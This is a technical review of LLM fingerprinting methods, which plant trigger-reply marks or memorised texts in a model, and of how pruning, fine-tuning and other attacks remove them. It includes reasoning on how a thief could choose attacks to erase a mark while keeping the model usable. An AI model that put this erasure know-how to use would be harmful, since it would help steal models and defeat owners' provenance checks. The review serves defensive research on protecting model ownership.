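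In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked the same questions before and after, in nine languages. Each prompt included a passage that contained the answer. With greedy decoding, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. When they sampled ten answers per question and counted the question as solved if any of them was right, the share solved fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

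Of the questions that the original model answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice, the pruned model could answer 39% in Swahili and 12% in English only as multiple choice. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among all tokens. One worked example in the prompt cut the loss in written accuracy from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

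Demotion explains only some of the failures. For 30.2% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong with greedy decoding, at least one of ten samples was right, compared with about 20% for the unpruned model's errors. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which sample is right. Many of the questions that all ten samples missed had been wrong before pruning too. Smaller Qwen models lost at least as much accuracy on multiple choice as on written answers, which suggests that they had lost the answers themselves.

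The scoring rule may also count some acceptable answers as losses. In one example, the original model gave "around 1427" as the date the Azores were discovered, and the pruned model gave "the 15th century". The second answer is less precise but true, and the program marked it wrong because it did not contain the expected text.

These questions mainly measure reading, since the passage supplies the answer. They are a weak test of whether the model can recall facts from its weights. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that unstructured pruning harmed recall of facts once it removed more than about 30% of the weights, while the ability to use information in the prompt survived the removal of 60% to 70%. So a pruned model that has only lowered the rank of an answer in the passage may still have lost many facts.

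### From single weights to whole heads

The sampling result and the thresholds from 2023 don't necessarily apply to structured pruning. Wanda leaves every head and neuron with some of its weights, so each can still contribute a weaker version of what it did before. Structured pruning deletes whole heads and neurons, so answers that depended on them may disappear completely. It also does far more damage at the same percentage. Zeroing half of the weights lowered Qwen3-8B's written accuracy in English by about one point, while deleting half of the heads and neurons left the Llama model close to guessing on MMLU and ARC.

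He and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues also found the gap between multiple choice and written answers after deleting whole blocks or layers. No one in these studies repeated the ten-sample test on a model pruned by Taylor scores, so it is unclear whether the answers it loses are only ranked lower or are gone entirely. The arithmetic test on Llama 3.1 suggests that at least some of the underlying skills are damaged.

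One structured pruning experiment measured how well models repeat training text word for word, an ability closer to a fingerprint. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that deleting redundant attention heads substantially reduced this ability in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, all small open models for research, while performance on the text that guided the pruning held up or improved. Random deletion sometimes removed more of the memorised text. After random deletion, GPT-2-XL could complete 330 passages from a 32-token opening, compared with 473 after targeted deletion, but its perplexity on WikiText rose from 10.08 to 146.82. Ordinary language ability can therefore survive the loss of memorised text, which is what EverTracer's fingerprint consists of.

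## EverTracer: the claim that Taylor pruning is the realistic attack

Xu and colleagues fingerprinted LLaMA-2-7B by having it memorise ordinary news texts, then pruned it with each of LLM-Pruner's four criteria. They could still detect 72% of the texts after Taylor pruning, far more than after the other three. They considered this especially notable because they regard Taylor pruning as "the most knowledge-preserving and thus realistic option for attackers", citing Ma and colleagues. An owner who agrees would judge a fingerprint mainly by how well it survives Taylor pruning.

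### The argument and its source

EverTracer argues that Taylor pruning is the realistic attack because a thief needs a model that still works. He will accept some loss of quality but wants to lose as little as possible, and Taylor pruning loses the least. The paper leaves implicit that the attack is also easy to carry out, since the tool is public and prunes a model of this size in minutes.

Ma and colleagues wrote about making models smaller and cheaper to run, and do not discuss theft, attackers or fingerprints, so the word "realistic" is an inference by Xu and colleagues. The cited results only partly support the premise about quality, because element-wise Taylor pruning came last on ChatGLM and the comparison left out L1. By the time Xu and colleagues wrote, FLAP had also done less damage to LLaMA-7B than Taylor pruning, so a thief who cared only about preserving knowledge would have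 had better options.

The inference from "preserves the most" to "realistic" also depends on what the thief is trying to do. If he prunes only to save memory, he will choose by quality alone, and the claim describes him well. If he prunes to get rid of a fingerprint, he has a different problem to solve:

choose the criterion and ratio with the lowest FSR, as long as the loss of quality stays within his limit

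Taylor pruning makes it easier to stay within the limit, but only a test on fingerprinted models can show which criterion gives the lowest FSR.

### An earlier pruning test

The pruning test follows *Double-I Watermark* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a hidden mark for models that a business has fine-tuned on its own data. The owner trains the model to change its answer to a yes-or-no question when a secret word or symbol appears. In one version, the question is whether a sentence begins with a fruit. The model learns to answer "Yes" if the sentence starts with the letters "ms" and "No" if it starts with any other pair of letters. To check a suspect model, the owner asks 100 questions with the secret letters and 100 without, then uses a statistical test to check whether the answers differ.

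Li and colleagues put three versions of this mark into LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B and pruned the models by 20% with LLM-Pruner. Every pruned model gave the marked answer to all 100 questions with the secret and the opposite answer to all 100 without it. A broken model that always gave the same answer would have failed this test, so the mark survived. Li and colleagues do not name the pruning criterion or report how well the pruned models still worked.

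Xu and colleagues took the tool and the idea of treating pruning as an attack from earlier work, but the comparison of four criteria, the quality measurements and the choice of pruning ratios are their own.

### Detecting memorised news

To fingerprint a model with EverTracer, the owner picks 100 texts and fine-tunes the model on them with LoRA, without using a secret question or a fixed reply. In the pruning test, LLaMA-2 trained for 20 epochs on texts from AG News, a collection of news articles. The owner also fine-tunes a second copy of the model, the reference model, on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. Each training run takes less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

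A model that has memorised a text gives it a higher probability than it gives to near copies. To measure this, the owner uses T5-Base, a small language model from Google, to replace about 30% of the tokens in each text, and makes five pairs of variants this way. For a text x, the drop in probability is:

drop(x) = log p(x) − average of log p over the variants of x

A large drop alone does not prove memorisation. Any model finds stock phrases probable, and changing words in them lowers the probability sharply. The reference model has learned the style of the collection without seeing the text itself, so the owner subtracts its drop:

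score(x) = drop in the suspect model − drop in the reference model

Suppose the suspect model gives a text a log probability of −40 and gives the variants −100 on average, a drop of 60. If the reference model gives −75 and −105, its drop is 30 and the text scores 30. For an article that neither model has seen, both drops might be about 30, and the score would be close to zero. (Xu and colleagues print the first subtraction the other way round. Memorised texts would then get the lowest scores, so their program presumably reverses the sign.)

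The owner needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which not every online service provides. This access falls between black-box and white-box, and Xu and colleagues call the method gray-box.

Besides the FSR, which allows at most 5% false positives, EverTracer reports the AUC, the chance that a random fingerprint text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Before pruning, LLaMA-2 had an FSR of 98% and an AUC of 0.99.

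Memorising the AG News texts as a fingerprint also lowered LLaMA-2's average accuracy on 16 language tasks from 54.8% to 52.4%. With texts from XSum, another news collection, the average was 55.1%, but the pruning test covers only the AG News version.

### What each criterion costs LLaMA-2

Xu and colleagues first pruned an unfingerprinted LLaMA-2 at every whole percentage from 5% to 25% and measured its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The table shows five of the 21 ratios.

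| Pruning ratio | Taylor | Random | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unpruned) | 48.37 | 48.37 | 48.37 | 48.37 |
| 5% | 49.80 | 51.69 | 92.51 | 99.25 |
| 10% | 53.33 | 56.55 | 135.13 | 241.84 |
| 15% | 58.11 | 60.67 | 294.00 | 327.98 |
| 20% | 65.86 | 73.46 | 394.08 | 654.82 |
| 25% | 76.09 | 87.93 | 1540.47 | 1050.51 |

Taylor pruning had the lowest perplexity at all 21 ratios, and random pruning had the second lowest. These results support the premise about quality better than the cited paper does, at least for LLaMA-2, because they include L1 pruning.

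L1 pruning at 20% multiplied perplexity by more than 13, and L2 pruning by 8, so the pruned models would have been of little use to a thief. Xu and colleagues therefore attacked the fingerprints by pruning only 5% under L1 and L2, but 20% under Taylor and random. They describe these ratios as moderately aggressive and assume that the thief will accept a moderate loss of performance.

Pruning 5% of the model with L1 or L2 roughly doubled its perplexity, which is more damage than random or Taylor pruning did at 25%. A thief who used magnitude pruning would therefore end up with a larger model that predicts text less well than random or Taylor pruning would give.

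The gap between Taylor and random pruning is much smaller. Randomly pruning 17% of the model gave a perplexity of 66.37, about the same as Taylor pruning 20%, and randomly pruning 10% matched Taylor pruning 13%. Taylor pruning therefore lets the thief remove about three more percentage points of the model for the same perplexity. The real advantage may be larger, since perplexity can miss damage to other abilities and Xu and colleagues report no other measure of quality after pruning.

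The results at all 21 ratios also suggest that the percentages count heads and neurons, not parameters. Each layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 32 heads, so the program can remove a seventh head only once the ratio passes 21.9%. Between 21% and 22%, perplexity under L1 jumped from 642 to 1,277. It also jumped at 7%, 10%, 13%, 16% and 19%, where one more head is removed, and changed much less in between. If this reading is right, the "20%" attack removed six heads and about a fifth of the neurons from each pruned layer. With the layers that LLM-Pruner usually skips left intact, that is only 15% to 16% of the parameters, less than the 20% in Ma and colleagues' main experiment.

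The jumps also suggest that magnitude pruning collapses on this model mainly because it removes attention heads, since removing more neurons between the jumps hardly changed perplexity under L1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's tests on GPT-2 instead suggested that removing neurons does more damage.

### What survives the four attacks

The next table gives the FSR, in percent, of four fingerprints in LLaMA-2 after each attack. EverTracer's AUC is in brackets. The last row repeats the perplexity of the unfingerprinted model at the same ratio.

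| Fingerprint | Unpruned | Taylor, 20% | Random, 20% | L2, 5% | L1, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverTracer | 98 (0.99) | 72 (0.95) | 27 (0.84) | 16 (0.74) | 13 (0.74) |
| HashChain | 90 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| ProFlingo | 100 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Perplexity* | 48.37 | 65.86 | 73.46 | 92.51 | 99.25 |

Xu and colleagues point out that EverTracer has the highest FSR under Taylor pruning. But its lead over HashChain is only two points, and a single reply moves HashChain's score by ten, so the two methods did about equally well. Under the other three criteria, HashChain had the higher FSR.

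HashChain kept at least three of its ten replies under every attack. Russinovich and colleagues require only two, so none of the four attacks would have prevented detection. ProFlingo stayed clearly above the 4% ceiling for unrelated models after random and L2 pruning, but not after Taylor and L1 pruning.

EverTracer's low scores are also stronger evidence than they look. If the model had never seen the owner's texts, about 5 of the 100 would pass by chance. The chance of 13 or more passing would be about 1.5 in 1,000, and of 27 or more, far below one in a billion. These estimates assume that the 5% threshold is exact, but the owner has to set it from a limited sample of unseen texts. The fingerprint texts and the unseen texts come from the same collection, so a model trained on neither would have an AUC near 0.5. The lowest AUC after pruning was 0.74. The signal therefore remains usable,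 as Xu and colleagues claim, even where the FSR has fallen below 30%.

Instructional Fingerprinting failed completely, even at the 5% cuts. Xu and colleagues planted it with LoRA instead of the full fine-tuning that its inventors also tested. They suspect that LoRA makes the trigger somewhat less persistent, so a fully fine-tuned version might have lasted longer. *CTCC* (2025), which introduces a fingerprint triggered by contradictions between conversation turns, reports that after a 10% cut, Instructional Fingerprinting had an FSR of 50% under Taylor pruning and 37.5% under random pruning.

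### Why the mark follows the model's quality

Taylor pruning did the least damage to both perplexity and EverTracer's FSR, followed by random, L2 and L1 pruning. HashChain also did best under Taylor pruning, but the other three criteria ranked in a different order. A thief who chooses the criterion that best preserves the model therefore also best preserves this kind of fingerprint.

One explanation is that the model stores the news texts in the same heads and neurons it uses to predict ordinary prose, so pruning by Taylor scores computed on ordinary text preserves both.

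Another explanation is the way EverTracer detects a text, which is by measuring how sharply its probability falls when some of the words change. Pruning adds error to all the model's probabilities, so a badly damaged model might still contain traces of the text that the test can no longer detect. The reference model doesn't correct for this error because, as far as Xu and colleagues describe the procedure, it stays unpruned. Pruning the reference model in the same way might show how much of the lost signal comes from general damage.

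The link between quality and memory need not hold in either case. The targeted head deletion in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* weakened it in GPT-2-XL, so a criterion that takes memory into account may separate the two where LLM-Pruner's Taylor score does not.

### Would a thief choose Taylor pruning?

Random pruning left perplexity about 12% higher than Taylor pruning did (73.46 against 65.86) and EverTracer's FSR lower (27% against 72%). A thief who wants to weaken this fingerprint would probably accept that increase, but which attack is realistic depends on his perplexity limit. At a limit of 70, Taylor pruning is the only one of the four attacks he can use. At 75 he can use random pruning, and at 100 he can use L1, which left the weakest fingerprint.

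Xu and colleagues effectively set the perplexity limit near 100 by including the L1 attack among those a thief might try. By that standard, random pruning is at least as realistic, since it leaves a smaller model with lower perplexity and needs no gradients or calibration text.

Part of the difference between Taylor and random pruning comes from the poorer quality of the randomly pruned model. A fair test would compare the fingerprints at equal perplexity, which Xu and colleagues did not do. Their perplexity figures and the additional results in *CTCC* allow a rough estimate for HashChain. Its FSR after random pruning was 60% at a 10% cut and 30% at a 20% cut. At a 17% cut, where random pruning matches the perplexity of Taylor pruning at 20%, the FSR should be about 40%, compared with 70% for Taylor pruning at 20%. With only ten questions the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that lower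 quality explains only some of the gap. The 20% results for all three older fingerprints are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs and are not independent evidence.

There are no results for EverTracer at other ratios. Taylor pruning would reach the perplexity of the random attack at a ratio of 24% or 25%. Pruning the first 20% lowered the fingerprint's FSR by 26 points. Pruning the next 4 or 5% would have to lower it by another 45 points to match random pruning, which seems unlikely unless the fingerprint collapses suddenly.

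The best defence of the original claim is that a thief can easily measure the model's quality but cannot measure the FSR, because he has no access to the owner's secret texts. He might therefore choose a pruning criterion by quality and end up with Taylor pruning. He may also not know which kind of fingerprint the model has, and no criterion is best against all of them. Random pruning did more harm than Taylor pruning to EverTracer and HashChain, but Taylor pruning almost erased ProFlingo.

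However, a thief who knows how a fingerprinting method works can test attacks on his own copy of the model. He could plant a fingerprint using his own texts, prune the copy with each criterion and compare the results. For EverTracer, this would take two training runs of under half an hour each, plus about an hour to produce the variants of 100 texts. Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief knows the method in this way. An owner facing such a thief would need to know the worst result among all attacks that leave the model usable, and for EverTracer the Taylor result alone would be too optimistic.

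The experiment is too small to settle how much worse the random attack is. It covers one model, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across random draws, although different draws remove different heads. They measured perplexity on the model without a fingerprint and the FSR on the models with one, so the quality of the models they attacked is unknown. They also did not apply recovery tuning after pruning. Recovery tuning could narrow the quality gap between the two criteria and might also affect the fingerprint.

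*Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025), which shares its first author with EverTracer, uses the same pruning ratios, 5% for L1 and L2 and 20% for Taylor and random. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead tests random, L1 and Taylor pruning each at 5%, 10% and 20%. Equal ratios make the criteria easier to compare, but the damage still differs, since pruning 20% under L1 ruins a model that pruning 20% under Taylor leaves usable.

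## Other fingerprint tests: when Taylor pruning removes the mark and when it does not

In the EverTracer experiment, Taylor pruning did the least harm to both the model and the fingerprint. In tests of other fingerprints, it erased some and left others intact. It did more harm than random pruning to fingerprints that consist of optimised prompts, although it does less harm to the model.

Most of these tests come from one research group. Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han, two of EverTracer's three authors, also worked on *CTCC* and on four of the six papers discussed below. Three of the group's papers cut 20% under Taylor and random pruning and 5% under L1 and L2. Because the same group chose these settings each time, their reuse isn't evidence that other researchers think a thief would prune by these amounts.

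The group usually gives a pruning percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of heads and neurons, as EverTracer's perplexity figures suggest, a 5% cut removes one of the 32 heads in each pruned layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 10% cut removes three and a 20% cut removes six.

### Two ways to plant the same mark

The most useful comparison comes from two papers that pruned the same model in the same four ways. The model was WizardMath-7B, a version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned for maths. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* added the fingerprints with LoRA adapters, while *Fingerprint Vector* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

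Both papers tested two fingerprints. Instructional Fingerprinting uses odd multilingual triggers and a fixed reply. UTF builds its triggers and replies from under-trained tokens, which the model learned poorly because they were rare in pretraining.

Each mark also came in two versions. In the direct version, the owner trains WizardMath itself. In the transferred version, the owner trains the mark into the original LLaMA-2 and copies the change across. With full fine-tuning, the copy is a subtraction followed by an addition:

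τ = θ(marked LLaMA-2) − θ(LLaMA-2)

θ(marked WizardMath) = θ(WizardMath) + λτ

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and λ, normally 1, sets the strength of the mark. The LoRA version does the same with an adapter. The method is meant to save work, since an owner with many models derived from one base has to train the mark only once.

### Prompts that leave the model unchanged

*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses optimised prompts of the ProFLingo type. The prompts contain 64 adjustable tokens, placed in the cells of a small Markdown table because a filter is less likely to flag a table of strange entries than a string of gibberish.

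A prompt found on one model may depend on a quirk that any change to the weights removes. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for prompts that work on several related models and under several chat templates (the formatting that surrounds a user's message). The search maximises the average log probability of the chosen answer over all combinations of model and template. Their strongest version used LLaMA-2-7B, its structurally pruned relative Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, and two templates.

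The table gives the FSR in percent. Its second column lists how much Taylor and random pruning cut. For the Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF rows, L1 and L2 pruning cut 5%.

| Fingerprint | Taylor and random cut | Before pruning | Taylor | Random | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, LoRA, direct | 20% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, LoRA, transferred | 20% | 100 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
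| Instructional Fingerprinting, full, direct | 20% | n/a | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, full, transferred | 20% | 87.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| UTF, LoRA, direct | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UTF, LoRA, transferred | 20% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| UTF, full, direct | 20% | n/a | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UTF, full, transferred | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
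| SRAF, one model, one template | 5% | 78 | 14 | 44 | near 0 | near 0 |
| SRAF, one model, one template | 10% | 78 | 4 | 20 | near 0 | near 0 |
| SRAF, strongest version | 5% | 98 | 72 | 78 | near 0 | near 0 |
| SRAF, strongest version | 10% | 98 | 14 | 38 | near 0 | near 0 |

### What the planted marks show

Taylor pruning damaged the LoRA-planted Instructional Fingerprinting marks more than any other attack, except on the direct version, where random pruning did equal damage. The Taylor cut was four times as deep as the L1 and L2 cuts, so depth alone could explain why it did more harm than they did. The result therefore doesn't show that the Taylor criterion selectively removes such marks.

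Random pruning at the same depth is the fairer comparison, but the results are inconsistent. The transferred mark lost 70 points under Taylor and none under random, while the direct mark was lost completely under both. In *CTCC*, at a 10% cut, the same kind of mark did slightly better under Taylor than under random.

With full fine-tuning, by contrast, Instructional Fingerprinting kept every reply after the 20% Taylor cut. Each remaining loss in those rows is a single reply, since the percentages move in steps of 12.5, which implies eight triggers. The transferred mark rose from 87.5% to 100% after three of the four cuts. Pruning presumably did not strengthen it, so differences of one reply are best treated as noise.

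Whether a fingerprint survives also depends on the verification rule. *Instructional Fingerprinting* sets the default threshold at 100%, so both LoRA versions also fail verification after L1 and L2 pruning, despite scoring 50% to 90%. A looser rule would be defensible here because neither unmarked model in the LoRA-FP experiments ever gave an expected reply, which makes three correct replies out of ten hard to attribute to chance.

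Pruning hardly affected UTF. Its lowest score was 90%, for the transferred LoRA version after the Taylor cut. Neither paper measured how well WizardMath worked after the cuts, so the high scores don't show whether the thief would have had a usable model. On plain LLaMA-2, these cuts raised perplexity by between a third and a factor of two, and WizardMath probably degraded similarly.

### What the optimised prompts show

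SRAF used equal ratios for Taylor and random pruning, which makes its results easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues report ten comparisons, covering five versions of the fingerprint at two ratios, and Taylor pruning left fewer working prompts than random pruning in all of them. For the simplest 64-token version at a 5% ratio, the scores were 14% after Taylor pruning and 44% after random pruning. Taylor pruning also scored lower than random pruning in EverTracer's test of ProFLingo.

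General damage to the model can't explain the loss. EverTracer reports that a 5% Taylor cut barely raised LLaMA-2's perplexity, while SRAF reports that the same cut took the simplest version of its fingerprint from 78% to 14%. Against this kind of fingerprint, Taylor pruning gives a thief a very effective attack that also damages the model least of the four criteria.

The joint search raised the FSR after 5% Taylor pruning from 14% to 72%. Adding the pruned relative alone raised it to 40%, and adding the templates as well accounted for the rest. After 10% Taylor pruning, the FSR with the joint search was only 14%. Unrelated models answered at most 8% of the strongest version's prompts as intended, so the margin at 10% is about three questions out of fifty.

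Wang and colleagues do not know why training on a pruned model helps so much. They suspect that it forces the prompt to rely on features shared by the whole model family. Similarity in the weights is evidently not the reason. By their measure, WizardMath's weights are nearly identical to LLaMA-2's, yet prompts optimised on both models worked on fewer than 10% of attempts across fine-tuned models. The pruned model's weights are much less similar to LLaMA-2's, but prompts optimised with it worked on about 22% of attempts.

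Every version failed after L1 or L2 pruning. Prompts optimised directly on a particular compressed model could work very well on that model (90% for one and 88% for another), but not on other compressed models. Each kind of compression seems to create its own exploitable quirks, which an owner can't search for without the compressed weights.

The fragility also appears outside LLaMA-2, and when pruning zeroes single weights instead of deleting whole components. On Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 10% of the weights with Wanda halved the simplest version's FSR, from 64% to 32%. The strongest version scored 78% on the pruned model, but Wang and colleagues had optimised it on that same model, so the result is little evidence of how well it survives pruning that an owner hasn't anticipated.

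### Fingerprints read from inside the model

Some owners can examine the suspect model directly, for instance after a court orders an audit. Methods for this case compare two models' internals, and most don't need a secret query.

The simplest fingerprint tests compare weights. PCS joins all of each model's weights into one vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. ICS first combines the weights of the last two layers into quantities that stay the same when someone disguises a model in certain ways, such as reordering its neurons. REEF needs a layer's activations, and *AttnDiff* needs the attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one.

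AttnDiff feeds the model 60 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each attention head, it subtracts one sentence's attention map from the other's, which leaves the change that the contradiction causes. It summarises that change by its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of the main patterns in a matrix. Like REEF, it then compares models through a table of similarities between test inputs.

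The next table comes from AttnDiff's experiments on nine public pruned versions of LLaMA-2-7B. Six are Sheared-LLaMA models, which are smaller and dense, and three have individual weights set to zero. Each method's score means something different, so only the last column, AUC, allows a direct comparison between methods. The AUC is computed over a wider pool of 36 related and 33 unrelated models, including fine-tuned and merged ones.

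| Method | What the owner needs from the suspect model | Score, six structured | Score, three unstructured | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ICS | weights | 0.35–0.61 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Logits | the score of every possible next token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| REEF | activations | 0.93–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AttnDiff | attention maps | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 |
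| LLMmap | text replies | 0.71–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.89 |
| ProFLingo | text replies | 0.02–0.10 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.84 |

Structured pruning defeats PCS because it removes rows and columns, so the two lists of weights that PCS compares no longer line up. PCS still works when pruning only zeroes individual weights, because the remaining weights keep their positions.

None of the nine models was pruned with any of LLM-Pruner's four criteria, so the table can't be used to compare Taylor with random pruning. Zhang and colleagues used LLM-Pruner to test REEF. They deleted between 10% and 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters in heads and neurons, up to 27 of its 32 layers, or up to 60% of its channels, without any tuning afterwards. REEF recognised the model every time, even when perplexity was so high that the model would be useless to a thief. They did not compare pruning criteria. But if REEF can recognise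 a model that has lost 90% of its parameters, a different choice of heads at a 20% cut seems unlikely to matter much.

The mathematics explains part of this robustness. Both REEF and AttnDiff reduce each model to a table K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between test inputs i and j, after subtracting the averages. They then compute:

score = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and a cosine changes little when the tables change slightly. AttnDiff proves that if pruning changes the table by a fraction ε of its size, the score falls by at most 2ε². For one Sheared-LLaMA model, ε was 0.097, so the score could fall by at most 0.019, and it fell by 0.012. For unrelated models, ε is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any score, as it should.

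The proof assumes a small ε and does not show that ε stays small after pruning, which is only an observation. One possible reason it stays small, which no experiment here tests, is that pruning heads and neurons leaves the embedding table unchanged, and every layer's activations still contain the original token embeddings. Two models that share an embedding table would then look alike even after losing most of their heads and neurons.

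Both methods look weaker on AttnDiff's larger pool. With a threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 related ones. AttnDiff missed 8 at a threshold of 0.9, and at 0.25 it found all 36 but also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models. No single threshold separated the two groups perfectly, despite AUCs near 0.99. The pool mixes pruning with other changes, so these errors can't be attributed to pruning in particular.

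In practice, the tester's access to the model matters more than the pruning criterion. A thief who offers a stolen model only as a text service blocks PCS, ICS, REEF and AttnDiff without pruning anything, because these tests need more than text replies. He has to change the model or filter the questions to evade Instructional Fingerprinting, UTF or SRAF, which need only text replies.

### Was the mark trained deeply enough?

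The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on WizardMath suggests that a mark survives pruning if training made it strong enough. The FSR before pruning doesn't measure this strength, because it counts only whether the expected reply appears. Suppose one model gives its fingerprint reply a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.9999. Both score 100%. If pruning divides the odds of the reply by 20, the first probability falls to about 0.06 and that fingerprint is lost, while the second falls only to 0.998 and its fingerprint still looks intact.

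Two other results fit this account. In *Fingerprint Vector*, the FSR rose as λ increased from 0.1 to 1, so the strength of a mark is a matter of degree. In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), a separate research group, trained a mark so that the model would still give the reply if only a tenth of the difference between the owner's model and the base model remained. At full strength, such a mark should be much stronger than the reply requires.

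The test on WizardMath set individual weights to zero, smallest first, and measured how often the model gave the fingerprint reply over repeated samples. The mark survived intact with half of the weights removed, while a fully fine-tuned Instructional Fingerprinting mark fell to 0.83. Both disappeared at 60%. TRAP, an earlier optimised-prompt fingerprint, fell to 0.87 with 10% of the weights removed and to 0 with 30%, which agrees with SRAF's finding that such prompts break easily.

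The experiment deleted individual weights, not heads or neurons, and did not use Taylor scores, so it supports the idea only indirectly. Deleting random weights erased every fingerprint sooner than deleting small ones, which Yamabe and colleagues attribute to the greater general damage that random deletion does to the model.

No experiment isolates training depth under structured pruning. The two WizardMath papers differ in their use of LoRA, but also in the number of triggers and possibly in how they formatted them. The transferred LoRA mark also outlasted the direct one under all four cuts, although both adapters had the same training settings. UTF is the hardest case to explain by depth, because its marks survived every pruning attack, but the FSR dropped to zero when Xu, Liu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their marked models. Depth therefore cannot be a single quantity that protects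 a mark against every attack.

### Few weights or many?

A mark that depends on a handful of heads should be easier to remove by luck than one the model can produce in several ways. A rough calculation shows what random pruning can say about this. A cut that deletes 6 of 32 heads in a layer spares any particular head with a probability of 26/32, or 81%. If a mark needs k particular heads and all of them are in pruned layers, it survives with a probability of about:

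(26/32)ᵏ

That is 35% for five heads and 12.5% for ten. UTF survived random pruning at 20% in all four versions, and Instructional Fingerprinting did so in three of four, with at most one reply lost. So these marks probably don't rely on many indispensable heads. They could rely on very few indispensable heads or on many interchangeable ones, and the results are consistent with either.

The exception is the direct LoRA mark, which lost all ten replies. All ten triggers lead to the same Japanese word, so they may depend on a shared component that pruning removed. This is a guess, and LoRA-FP reports only one figure for random pruning, so an unlucky draw could also explain the loss.

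A LoRA adapter on every eligible layer alters nearly all of the model's large matrices, but the reply may still depend on a small part of that change, so how widely training spread the change does not answer the question either. An owner could check directly with the τ from *Fingerprint Vector*, which records exactly what the mark changed. They could erase τ from one head at a time, see which erasures make the reply disappear, and compare those heads with the ones that Taylor pruning deletes.

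### Triggers that the calibration text never contains

The last explanation is that Taylor scores are computed on calibration text that contains none of the owner's triggers. Taylor pruning should therefore quickly remove heads and neurons that serve only a strange trigger, while random pruning does not target them. At the same ratio, Taylor pruning should preserve marks with unnatural triggers less well than random pruning does, and marks that resemble ordinary text better.

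EverTracer's fingerprint, which uses news articles, and HashChain's, which uses plain questions, survived Taylor pruning far better than random pruning. ProFLingo and all versions of SRAF, whose prompts are close to gibberish, survived random pruning better than Taylor pruning, as did the transferred LoRA mark.

UTF doesn't fit this pattern, because its triggers are as unnatural as any and Taylor pruning barely affected them. Perhaps a model can recognise an under-trained token from its unusual embedding alone, which deleting heads and neurons does not change, but nobody has tested that. The comparison between the groups is also confounded, because the owner trained the news articles and the plain questions into the model, whereas ProFLingo and SRAF only exploit behaviour that was already there. The ProFLingo and SRAF prompts might be fragile for that reason, whatever text was used to compute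 the Taylor scores, although this would not explain why Taylor pruning damages them more than random pruning does.

The calibration explanation is therefore still a conjecture, but it is easy to test. Salim and colleagues preserved a pruned model's maths ability by changing only the calibration text. One could repeat the experiment on a fingerprinted model, computing the Taylor scores once on books alone and once on books mixed with the owner's triggers. If the mark survives pruning only in the second case, the missing triggers caused its loss in the first.

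## Fine-tuning, merging and targeted erasure as alternatives to pruning

Instead of pruning a stolen model, a thief can try to remove its fingerprint by training the model further, merging it with another model or using a method designed to erase fingerprints. He can also leave the weights unchanged and interfere with the owner's test once the model is in service. Which method works best depends on the fingerprint. In most tests, ordinary fine-tuning destroys HashChain, which largely survives Taylor pruning. Random pruning damages EverTracer's fingerprint more than fine-tuning does.

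### Further training

Xu and colleagues planted fingerprints in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on one of three public instruction datasets: Alpaca (52,000 examples), ShareGPT (6,000) or Dolly (15,000). Each table cell lists the three resulting FSRs in percent, in that order. The two EverTracer rows differ in which news collection the model memorised.

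| Fingerprint | Falcon | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashChain | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 50 / 25 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 75 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ProFLingo | n/a | 100 / 74 / 74 | 65 / 66 / 77 | n/a |
| EverTracer, AG News | 90 / 72 / 82 | 79 / 76 / 78 | 18 / 32 / 89 | 19 / 19 / 38 |
| EverTracer, XSum | 93 / 93 / 82 | 96 / 98 / 97 | 15 / 94 / 94 | 96 / 96 / 91 |

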